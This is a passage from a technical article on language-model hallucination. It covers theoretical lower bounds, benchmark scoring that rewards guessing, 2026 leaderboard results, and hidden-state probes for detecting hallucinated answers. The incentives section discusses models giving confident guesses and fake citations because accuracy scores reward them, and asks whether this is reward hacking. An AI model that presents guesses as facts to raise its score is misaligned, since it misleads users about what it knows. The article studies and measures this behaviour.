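where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. Suppose that sr is 0.20, the model is perfectly calibrated and N is 100 million. The bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so at least 18% of the output is wrong. With one million examples, it drops to about 8%. The paper's summary, that 20% singletons imply at least 20% hallucinations, is thus an approximation for very large datasets.

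The bound builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample that appears exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of further statements would concern people who aren't in the data. A calibrated base model still produces dates for such people, and almost all of those dates are wrong.

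The proof makes several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors.
- The correct answers are random and independent of each other.
- There is one way to write each fact.
- Questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when the data is noisy or a fact can be stated in several ways. Calibration is the more important condition. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but post-training can increase it, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to a finished chatbot that can abstain.

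An earlier theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) shows that the theorem's lower bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough, which might suggest that more data could solve the problem. The paper then derives new lower bounds to complement the old one.

The theory has some experimental support. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) studied the relationship in a controlled setting. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that hallucination in Miao and Kearns's simulations changed with the novelty of the training data, as the theory predicts. But Miao and Kearns note that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution, which researchers often can't observe. Researchers therefore can't simply calculate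 the bound for a commercial model.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked for a birthday it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and any other response earns 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

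Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). An answer that is 80% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so abstaining is better.

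Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 | 0 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds a third of a point, which corresponds to t = 0.25. The right threshold depends on the use, because a wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz, but a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than an unanswered question.

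At t = 0.9, a program that always abstains beats both models. If the prompt stated the threshold, however, B could withhold its less certain answers and might score above zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold in the prompt, so that developers don't have to guess how cautious their model should be. They also want the rule in mainstream benchmarks, such as the software test SWE-bench, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence when most scoreboards reward accuracy.

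AA-Omniscience goes part of the way. Its main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This corresponds to t = 0.5, but the prompt tells the model to answer if it is confident and doesn't mention the penalty. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the score is flawed, because a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

### Objections to the incentive argument

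*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because guessing earns points. It argues that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so incentives can change the style of the output but can't remove the cause of hallucinations.

The SimpleQA results are evidence against the stronger part of this objection. Two OpenAI models had almost the same accuracy, but one abstained on 1% of questions and the other on 52%. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more likely. The comparison doesn't show which part of training caused this difference, and the models differ in other ways too.

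*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate them experimentally. The study compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but what counts as an honest response differs. The study describes this as complementing the theory rather than correcting it. Guessing raises accuracy scores as a matter of arithmetic, but how much those scores have shaped the behaviour of actual models is an empirical question.

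Others argue that no scoring rule can eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The two results are compatible because they define failure differently. Under the proof's definition, answering "I don't know" would also be a failure to match the ground truth.

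*The System Hallucination Scale* also attributes hallucination to post-training, which optimises for the ratings of people who prefer responses that agree with them. A better penalty for wrong answers on benchmarks wouldn't remove the pressure to agree with raters.

### Results for the models of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience to version 1.1 in October 2026. On 1 November, a different model led on each of three measures calculated from the same answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

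Simple arithmetic on these figures gives a clearer picture of two of the models. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. For Carbon, we can combine the net score with the hallucination rate:

| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
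| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |

These two models resemble A and B in the example above. Fable answers more questions correctly, while Carbon makes far fewer errors when it lacks the right answer. With a 3-point penalty for each error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2, although both might have answered differently if told about the penalty. Developers might prefer Fable if they plan to check every answer and Carbon if they can't.

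Argon has a lower hallucination rate than Carbon, although Carbon has the best net score and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes it as the model least likely to hallucinate. A model with a very low rate isn't necessarily useful. Before the October update, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small probably couldn't answer most of the test and abstained on almost all of those questions.

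Net scores have risen quickly. At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) but came third with a net score of 20. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the last version before the update.

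Scores from before and after October aren't comparable, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower as a result, though Fable's listed score rose from 43 to 46.

### How the choice of questions distorts a rate

Removing easy questions can multiply an error rate without any change in the model. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 850 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 50. The benchmark's owner then removes 800 questions that every model answers correctly:

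| | All 1,000 questions | The 200 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 50% |
| Net score | 75 | −25 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 67% | 67% |

The last rate stays the same because it excludes correct answers. It would change if the owner also removed questions on which the model was wrong or abstained.

Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult. This helps separate strong models, but it means the results don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong in ordinary use. Tom's Hardware concludes from Carbon's score of 54 that even the best models are far from reliable. That is fair for these questions, but the same model would probably score much higher on everyday ones. A developer who uses the error rate from a hard benchmark to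 forecast errors in ordinary use will also misjudge how many of a detector's flags are likely to be correct.

Contamination pushes a rate in the other direction. If a benchmark's questions and answers enter the training data, a model can repeat the answers without knowing more about the subject. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, so comparing scores on the two parts can reveal contamination. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. Widespread contamination should have made them higher. The average could still hide contamination in one or two models.

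Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and that a model answers every question. If its true error rate is 40%, the measured rate is about 41.8%, a negligible difference. If its true error rate is 2%, the measured rate is about 4.9%, more than double. (Both figures assume that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the reference.)

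*SimpleQA Verified* resolved conflicts between sources, which removed 145 of the 1,218 questions remaining at that stage (12%) and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 54.0% to 56.5%. It then removed another 73 questions to make the benchmark harder, and the score fell to 55.6%.

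## Training a hallucination probe on hidden states

A hallucination probe scores each answer, claim or token separately, which helps a reader see which ones to doubt, whereas a hallucination rate only describes a model on average. Training a probe takes little computation once the labels exist. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that comparing probes on every layer of a model takes about 30 seconds with 5,000 examples and one graphics processor.

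### From labelled answers to a threshold

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect answers from the model that the detector will monitor, and label them. Split them by question into training, validation and test sets, so that no question appears in two sets.
2. Run each question and answer through the model and store the hidden states. If the prompt and formatting are unchanged, these are practically the same hidden states that the model computed when it wrote the answer.
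3. Choose a token position and a layer. Each answer is now one vector h with a label y, which is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a supported one.
4. Standardise each entry of h by subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
6. Use the validation set to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an answer.

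The fifth step finds the weights w and the bias b that minimise

Σ BCE(y, p) + (1/2C) ‖w‖²

- p = sigmoid(w·h + b) is the probe's score for an answer.
- BCE(y, p), the binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a hallucinated answer and −log(1 − p) for a supported one. It is large when a confident score is wrong.
- ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.
- C sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller C means a stronger one.

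The penalty, known as L2 regularisation, matters because a hidden state can have 4,096 entries while the training set has only a few thousand answers, so a probe without it can fit noise in the training data. On instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues raised the mean AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957 by strengthening the penalty, lowering C from scikit-learn's default of 1 to 0.001. Regression on the full hidden state did worse than a probe limited to three directions chosen by partial least squares when there were 200 labelled answers or fewer, but better when there were 500 or more.

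Suppose the validation set contains 200 supported answers and the developer accepts a 10% false positive rate. The threshold is then the score that 20 of those answers exceed. With only 200 answers, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%.

The scores also depend on how common hallucinations were in the training data. If half of the training answers were hallucinated but only 10% are in use, p overestimates the probability of hallucination. Subtracting log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 from w·h + b corrects this, provided that hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers each resemble their training examples. A score of 0.65, which corresponds to w·h + b = 0.6, becomes sigmoid(−1.6) ≈ 0.17.

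### SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an influential early version of this approach, in 2023. It classifies a statement as true or false by feeding the hidden state of the statement's last token to a small neural network instead of a logistic regression.

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, use semantic entropy as the training label instead. The developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains a linear probe to predict it from the hidden states. Nobody has to judge which answers are correct, and the trained probe needs no extra samples. Obeso and colleagues describe its performance as competitive with sampling, though lower.

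These labels also share the main weakness of sampling, because a misconception that the model repeats is labeled reliable in the training data. A developer who can get correctness labels avoids this problem by training on those instead.

### Which token and which layer

A hidden state can only reflect the text up to its own token, so the token position determines how much of the answer a probe can use. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* compared three positions in single-sentence claims, using Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC was 0.55 at the first token, 0.77 at the second-last and 0.80 at the last. The first-token result is close to guessing, as expected, because the model has processed almost none of the claim at that point.

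The best layer is harder to predict. Lee and colleagues got their best results from layers 12 to 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found that performance peaked between layers 13 and 17 on three natural-language datasets.

Probes on Qwen models tend to work best at later layers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 and found median best layers of 19 out of 28, 25 out of 36 and 57 out of 64. The best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three, so its distance from the end varied less than its relative depth.

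Choosing a poor layer lowers the probe's performance moderately. Across three models and three datasets, Lee and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. The middle layer is therefore a reasonable default, but a developer with labelled data can train a probe on each layer and compare them on the validation set.

### A two-dimensional example

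The simplest probe uses the difference between two averages as its weights. Suppose that hidden states had only two entries, with a mean of (1, 0) for supported answers and (3, 1) for hallucinated ones. The difference is

δ = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1)

The point halfway between the means is (2, 0.5). Its score, 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, is the threshold. A new answer at (2.5, 0.2) scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.2, so the probe flags it.

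This probe ignores how widely answers scatter around their means. Suppose that within each group the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, and that they vary independently. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical method, divides each weight by the variance of its entry:

w = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1)

The midpoint now scores 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the new answer scores 0.5 × 2.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.45, so the probe no longer flags the answer. The answer's first entry is closer to the hallucinated mean, but its second entry, which is less noisy, is closer to the supported mean.

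When entries vary together, the formula becomes w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand answers. One remedy, called shrinkage, blends the estimated matrix with a much simpler one. Regularised logistic regression avoids estimating Σ by fitting the weights directly.

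### How much of the signal one direction carries

Lee and colleagues measured the size of this effect on real hidden states. They used paired examples from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, and read the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These are mean AUROC values over the nine combinations:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.834 |
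| Mean difference plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the last row, the paper's most striking result, that the mean difference is necessary for detection. But for a linear probe, this result follows almost automatically from the method. The difference between two means is always a single vector, however many features contribute to it. Removing that vector gives both groups the same mean, and the logistic regression that best fits such data gives every answer the same score, so any dataset would produce a value near 0.5.

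In the other rows, a single direction with no correction for scatter already ranks 83% of pairs correctly. The linear discriminant with shrinkage closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952, so most of the remaining improvement comes from correcting for scatter, as in the two-dimensional example. The benefit of the penalty is less certain, because regression without one scores 0.950 in an appendix.

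The signal is also spread widely across the hidden state. A probe limited to 100 randomly chosen entries still reached 0.840. When the researchers selected the 20 most useful entries separately in each of five parts of the data, only four appeared in all five selections. A large weight on an entry is therefore poor evidence that the entry "stores" hallucination.

### Averaging several layers with LayerMix

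Neighbouring layers carry similar but not identical information, and Lee and colleagues use this in a method called LayerMix:

1. For each layer, split the training data into five parts. Train a probe on four parts, test it on the fifth, rotate until each part has served as the test, and average the five AUROC values.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest averages.
3. Train one regularised probe on each of these layers, using all the training data.
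4. Score a new answer with all five probes and average the results.

LayerMix reached a mean AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer chosen with hindsight. It also beat CLAP (0.928), a more complex method that learns to combine layers with a small attention network. Using three or seven layers instead of five changed the result by no more than 0.002.

LayerMix improves on the middle layer by only 0.013, and most of that gain comes from finding a good layer. A developer who chooses one layer by cross-validation gets nearly the same accuracy and needs only one hidden state per answer.

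### Why paired examples limit the claim

These results concern how a model represents answers that someone else supplied, and Lee and colleagues restrict their claims to that setting. In a small pilot with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, they trained a probe on TruthfulQA pairs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.943 on other pairs. They then used the mean difference from the pairs to score 817 of the model's own answers, 370 of which were hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

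The mean differences for supplied and generated answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The pilot covers one model and one dataset, but its result is a serious reason for caution about using a probe trained on pairs to monitor generated answers.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons to think the direction reflects more than style. Answer length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.61 on their data. When they shifted Qwen's hidden states along the direction, accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied by 5.8 percentage points over the range they tested, while ten random directions had no systematic effect. Both results suggest that the direction is related to truth in supplied answers, but a probe for generated answers must still be trained on generated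 answers.

The same limit applies to Aiersilan's results for compressed models. Aiersilan stored each weight of three models in 4 bits, which lets an 8-billion-parameter model run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Linear probes reached AUROC values of 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, 0.921 to 0.960 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and 0.997 to 0.998 on question-answering pairs from HaluEval.

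The highest of these values are probably optimistic. Each dataset had 400 items, which left about 80 for testing, and Aiersilan appears to have chosen the best layer by its score on those test items. A fourth dataset, on which probes scored between 0.998 and 1.000, contains 400 statements built from only 78 facts, which means many facts must appear in both training and testing. The study is good evidence that probes still work on compressed models, but it has no full-precision comparison, so it doesn't show how much compression reduces accuracy.

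Paired data also make sampling methods look worse than they are. In Aiersilan's tests, these methods scored between 0.425 and 0.541. The samples depend only on the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt get essentially the same score, whichever is true. Aiersilan attributes the poor results to this mismatch between the methods and the data, not to the methods themselves.

### Linear or nonlinear probes

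A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each and combines the results. It can separate groups that no single weighted sum can, but it has more parameters to fit.

On paired examples, nonlinear probes did almost no better than linear ones. Lee and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.002 between an MLP and regularised logistic regression in all nine combinations, and Aiersilan found a difference of at most 0.01 in twelve. On claims from long texts, *Simple Factuality Probes* compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a nonlinear method that combines many decision trees. All four variants had AUROC values between 0.79 and 0.80 in validation.

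Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, argue that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns in individual tokens. They trained linear and MLP probes on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B, using the entity labels of Obeso and colleagues. The MLP scored higher on long factual answers (0.953 against 0.902) and trivia (0.922 against 0.834), while the linear probe scored slightly higher on health conversations (0.965 against 0.955).

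Several details weaken this evidence:

- For every probe and dataset, the paper lists the same value for AUROC and accuracy, to four decimal places. The two measures are calculated differently and would hardly ever agree so exactly.
- Perplexity scored 0.30 on trivia, far below guessing. Obeso and colleagues measured 0.90 on trivia answers from the same Llama model, although they scored only the answer entity.
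- The MLP used a new training loss, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the linear probe used it too.
- The paper gives layer 29 as the best for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Counting the input vectors as a layer might explain this.

Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different tasks, since classifying one word in a long text may require a more complex rule than classifying a complete supplied answer. That is possible, but nobody has tested it with the same loss, labels and layers for both kinds of probe. A regularised linear probe is the better starting point, and an MLP is worth keeping only if it outperforms the linear probe on held-out answers from the intended use.

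### Scoring tokens in long answers

The entity labels of Obeso and colleagues cover every token of an entity, although the error may be in only one of them. The researchers therefore combine a loss for individual tokens with a "span-max" loss, which considers only the highest score in each labelled span of text:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ a_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ BCE(y_s, max p_i)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over all labelled spans s. Tokens outside the spans count as supported. The factor a_i is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, because most tokens in a text don't belong to any entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most revealing token in each span.

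Suppose the phrase "born in 2002" is labeled "hallucinated", and a probe gives its four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token losses are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so training on them would raise the scores of harmless words such as "born". The span-max loss is only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11, because one token already has a high score. If the phrase were labeled "supported", the span-max loss would be −log(1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.30, and training would lower the highest score.

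There are two versions of the detector. The linear version leaves the language model unchanged. The other uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers before the probe, so that training can change the hidden states as well as the probe's weights. Here are the AUROC values for both, alongside two measures of uncertainty:

| Model and test data | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
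|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, long factual answers | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health conversations | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, health conversations | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

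Both probes clearly beat semantic entropy on long texts, including health questions that weren't in the training data. Some of the advantage may come from the labels, because a probe can learn the labeller's habits, whereas the uncertainty measures had no training. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap of 0.13 or more between the linear probe and semantic entropy.

On TriviaQA, token entropy outperformed the linear probe for the 8B model. It also detected more hallucinations at a 10% false positive rate, 86% compared with 76%. For short answers from a small model, it therefore makes sense to try entropy before collecting labels, since entropy needs no training.

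On long factual answers, the LoRA probe on the 70B model had the best recall, catching 72% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate. The linear probe caught 65% and semantic entropy 39%. Obeso and colleagues consider even the LoRA probe too unreliable for high-stakes use.

The probes also worked on mathematics problems, though they were trained only on entities. The researchers scored each solution by its highest token score. On the 70B model, the linear probe reached 0.86 and semantic entropy reached 0.79, but on the 8B model both reached about 0.85.

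The LoRA matrices alter the model's hidden states, so they also alter what it writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new token probabilities depart from the original ones. With equal weight on detection and on this penalty, the 8B model's AUROC was still 0.89. Its answers were about as good as the original model's, since a GPT-4.1 judge preferred them in 52.8% of comparisons. A developer can also generate answers with the original model and use the adapted copy only as a detector, but then every text must also be run through the copy.

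### Transfer between short and long texts and between models

A probe for detecting hallucinations in long answers needs at least some labelled long answers in its training data, although short answers are much easier to label. Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes trained on trivia answers with probes trained on long texts, using Llama-3.1-8B. On long texts, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower, and more trivia data didn't close the gap. On trivia, the probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 lower than the trivia-trained ones. LoRA probes for three other models reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 with 2,000 labelled long answers.

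A probe can also score text that another model wrote. The probe's own language model processes the text and computes the kind of hidden states the probe was trained on. Obeso and colleagues tested every combination of five models and found that AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored its own model's answers.

Larger models made better detectors, and answers from smaller models were easier to check. This is probably in part because small models lack the knowledge to recognise some true statements by larger ones. The larger models' LoRA matrices also had more parameters, which may also explain some of the difference. Similarly, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest of their models was usually the best detector on trivia, whichever model had written the answer.

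This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a direction trained on paired examples failed, since in both cases the model processes text it didn't write. The results may differ because Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on errors that language models had made naturally, unlike the errors in many paired examples.

### Scoring claims instead of tokens

*Simple Factuality Probes* describes a slower method that can detect false relations between real entities. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one as a complete sentence. An open-weight model then processes each sentence separately, and a probe scores the hidden state of the sentence's last token. The linear version of the probe uses an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. To display the score, the method maps it back to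 the part of the answer that contained the claim.

The study trained its probe on 1,500 to 4,500 claims per model, taken from answers on varied topics, then tested it on biographies of 30 people. AUROC rose from 0.726 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.758 for one with 405 billion. Obeso and colleagues reported higher values, but the tests differ in texts, labels and units, and the biographies were a new kind of text for the probe.

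On the 405B model, the probe used roughly a hundredth of the computation that sampling methods needed. It also did better than semantic entropy, although the study had the resources to run semantic entropy on only a fifth of the test claims. The probe still needs an extra model to split the text into claims and a separate pass for each claim, so it can't score tokens as they appear.

Probes on small models can again check text from larger ones. A probe on the 3B model scored 0.70 on claims by the 405B model, compared with 0.73 on the 3B model's own claims. On text from GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, scores ranged from 0.62 with a probe on the 3B model to 0.71 with one on the 405B model. A company that uses a closed API could therefore check the API's output with a probe on an open-weight model, but at this accuracy the scores would be a weak signal that needs support from other checks.

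### Prompt embeddings and prediction before the answer

Mrykhin and Malykh propose a method between a linear probe and LoRA. A language model first turns each token into an input vector, called an embedding. Their method inserts a few extra input vectors, typically five at the start of the text, and trains them together with the probe while the model's own weights stay fixed. With five vectors of 4,096 entries each, the method trains 24,577 numbers, including those in the probe. The extra vectors change the hidden states, so the model must process a finished answer again to obtain the score.

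They compared this with a linear probe on three sizes of Qwen3, using trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions that the models had answered themselves. AUROC rose reliably in eight of the nine combinations of model and question type. For the 32B model on trivia, it rose from 0.755 to 0.868. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both methods were close to chance.

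The linear probe may have been a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted it with C = 1, the weaker penalty that lowered Lee and colleagues' AUROC by about 0.02 at the best layer. On mathematics, the probe's score fell from 0.821 for the smallest model to 0.704 for the largest. This could be due to overfitting, though the errors of larger models may just be harder to detect. A fair comparison would tune C first. The prompt embeddings also take far longer to train than the probe, at about 85 minutes for the 8B model on trivia and about 27 hours for the 32B model on mathematics.

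The method can also predict a hallucination before the model writes anything, by probing the hidden states after the question but before the answer. In eight of the nine combinations, prompt-embedding probes that used only the question beat linear probes that had the complete answer. A system could use the probe's score to decide when to search for evidence first, instead of generating an answer it would reject.

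A score computed from the question alone can only estimate how likely the model is to fail on that question. If the model answers 1895 on one run and 1898 on the next, both answers get the same score. This score is therefore best for deciding how to handle a question, while checking a particular answer requires the hidden states from that answer. Both kinds of probe need testing before they are used on new material. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their datasets and tested on the third, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63.

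## Concept probes and the concepts that bear on hallucination

A hallucination probe scores each answer but doesn't explain the score. An answer that invents a person and one that gets a date wrong could both score 0.9, even though the errors may have different causes and need different fixes. Concept probes measure properties that might explain an error, such as whether the model recognises a name.

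### Making and testing a concept probe

A developer who wants to measure familiarity with people can follow four steps:

1. Choose examples that differ in the concept and in little else. The question "When was Marie Curie born?" could go with the same question about an invented person. The invented names should match the real ones in length and language, or the probe may learn to recognise odd spellings.
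2. Fit a direction to the hidden states, using either regularised logistic regression or the difference between the two means.
3. Check the readings on new examples, preferably of another kind, such as cities or songs.
4. Change the hidden state along the direction while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes as expected.

For the fourth step, let d be a direction of length 1. To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of d to the hidden state h, which gives h + αd. To remove the direction, the developer subtracts the part of h that lies along it, which gives h − (h·d)d. If h = (2, −1, 0.5) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading h·d is 0.4. Steering with α = 2 changes h to (3.2, 0.6, 0.5) and the reading to 2.4. Removal changes h to (1.76, −1.32, 0.5) and the reading to 0.

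A good result in the third step means that the hidden state contains information about the concept, but the model may not use that information. If steering towards "unfamiliar" makes the model decline questions about Marie Curie, while equally large changes in random directions don't, then the "unfamiliar" direction can influence abstention.

Kim and colleagues developed this approach for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To represent stripes, an analyst collects photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the image model's activations for the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. The analyst can then calculate how much the image model's score for "zebra" rises when the activations move slightly along that vector. *Making Corgis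 Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which studies attacks on such tools, describes a check that averages this sensitivity over many images and uses a t-test to compare it with the result for random images.

Researchers who study language models usually shift the hidden states much further and examine the resulting text. Large shifts have visible effects, but they can also produce hidden states unlike any that occur in normal use.

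A probe can also do well in the third step by picking up the wording of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question and simple facts about it, such as its topic. On 784 questions, a probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise. A probe for whether the model would decline or answer wrongly had a larger advantage, 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Anyone who claims that a probe measures what a model knows should make this comparison first.

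### Truth of a statement

The training contrast for truth is between true and false statements. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without labels. They completed each question in two ways, once with "yes" and once with "no", and fitted a probe whose two scores, p₁ and p₂, minimised

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term requires the two scores to add up to about 1, since only one completion can be true. The second stops the probe from giving both a score of 0.5. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Any property that one completion has and the other lacks would fit this formula as well as truth does.

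Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements on simple topics, such as which country a city is in. They also ran the causal test by shifting hidden states along the direction, which made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that truth probes often failed on negated statements, even when they worked on the plain versions. Bürger and colleagues (2024) traced this to a second direction, along which true and false statements swap sides when the sentence contains a negation. In simplified form, a probe's score is

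score = a·t + b·t·n

- t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.
- n is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.
- a and b are the probe's sensitivities to the two directions.

In training data without negations, n is always 1, so the probe has no way to tell the two directions apart. Suppose it ends up with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6:

| Statement | t | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
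| Curie was born in Paris | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Curie was not born in Paris | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Curie was not born in Warsaw | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The probe is right about both plain statements and wrong about both negated ones. Training on both forms lets it separate the two directions. This criticism applies fully to hallucination detection, because ordinary answers contain negations. They also contain conditions, comparisons and vague claims, and a probe needs testing on each.

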